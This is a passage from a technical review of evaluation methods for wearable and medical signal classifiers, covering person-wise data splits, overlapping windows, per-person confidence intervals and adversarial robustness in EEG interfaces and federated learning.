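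Overlapping windows add to the problem. *Human Activity Recognition Based on Wearable Sensor Data (2018)* points out that when neighbouring windows overlap by 50%, a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set, so half of the test window also appears in the training data. Splitting by person avoids this.

Max Little argues against always splitting data by person. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), he says that removing a whole person from the training data can remove a pattern the model needs, so a high error may reflect missing data. He adds that splitting by person does not fix other confounds. If all healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can still use age to make the diagnosis.

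Both points are right, but if a device won't be retrained for new patients, the test should include the missing pattern because the device will have to handle it. In the same article, Gaël Varoquaux recommends holding out later readings when a model will adapt to one person, and whole sites when it has to work at a new hospital. *Take it Personally (2026)*, a study of emotion detection from pulse signals, runs separate tests for new people and for later days from the same person.

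ROAST's evaluation combines these two situations. It used roughly the first 80% of the data to select patients and train the detector, and the rest for testing. The test therefore measures performance both on later readings from the selected patients and on readings from patients excluded from detector training, although the excluded patients' earlier records did influence the clusters.

Thousands of test windows can also make a result look more certain than it is. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, found that increasing the overlap between windows from zero to 75% produced almost four times as many windows but less than twice as much information. They also simulated pairs of equally accurate models and tested whether either was better for new people. A standard test that treated every window as independent wrongly found a difference 72.4% of the time,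 instead of the intended 5%. Comparing one average per person reduced this rate to 5.5%.

For $m$ people, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference between two methods is

$$\bar{d} \pm t_{m-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean of the per-person differences, $s_d$ is their standard deviation and $t_{m-1}$ is the critical value of Student's t distribution. Suppose the gain in recall for the nine excluded glucose patients averaged 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The interval would be 0.06 ± 0.077, which includes zero however many readings each patient has.

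### Adversarial training across people and devices

An alternative to excluding unusual people is to make everyone's data more alike before training. Researchers have tried this with brain-computer interfaces, which turn electrical signals from the scalp (EEG) into commands. Euclidean alignment transforms each person's signals so that their average covariance matrix becomes the identity. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy (2024)* reports that adversarial training on aligned signals improved clean and robust accuracy across four datasets and three networks. In these experiments, the training and test data came from the same person, mostly from different sessions. The paper leaves training across people to future work because individual differences make it "very challenging".

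Attacks on EEG do not always carry over between people either. *Tiny noise, big mistakes (2020)* studied interfaces that let people type by detecting brain responses to flashing symbols. Perturbations made for one person usually worked on others when the system relied on responses to steady flickering, but almost never when it relied on the P300, a brain response to a rare or expected event. For P300 systems, attacked signals from a few people may be poor examples of the attacks that others would face.

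The closest experiments on attacking only some groups come from federated learning, in which devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the copies. Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (2023) that adversarial training in this setting seriously reduced clean accuracy, especially when the devices held different kinds of data. Some devices also lack the computing power for adversarial training, so *FADE* (2022) divides the model into parts that weaker devices can train.

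In *Federated Robustness Propagation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021) let weaker devices train only on clean data and tried to pass robustness on to them. They divided digit images from five sources among 50 users. Averaging the users' models alone passed on little robustness. Their method also shares the means and variances that the network's normalisation layers record on attacked images. A user who cannot run attacks receives a weighted mix of these statistics, with most weight on users with similar clean data.

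With only 20% of users running attacks, robust accuracy was about 56%, compared with 62% for the best existing method with every user running them. A hospital could try the same approach by attacking some patients' records and keeping everyone else's clean data in training. ROAST uses no data from excluded patients to train its detector, so their data cannot similarly influence what it learns.
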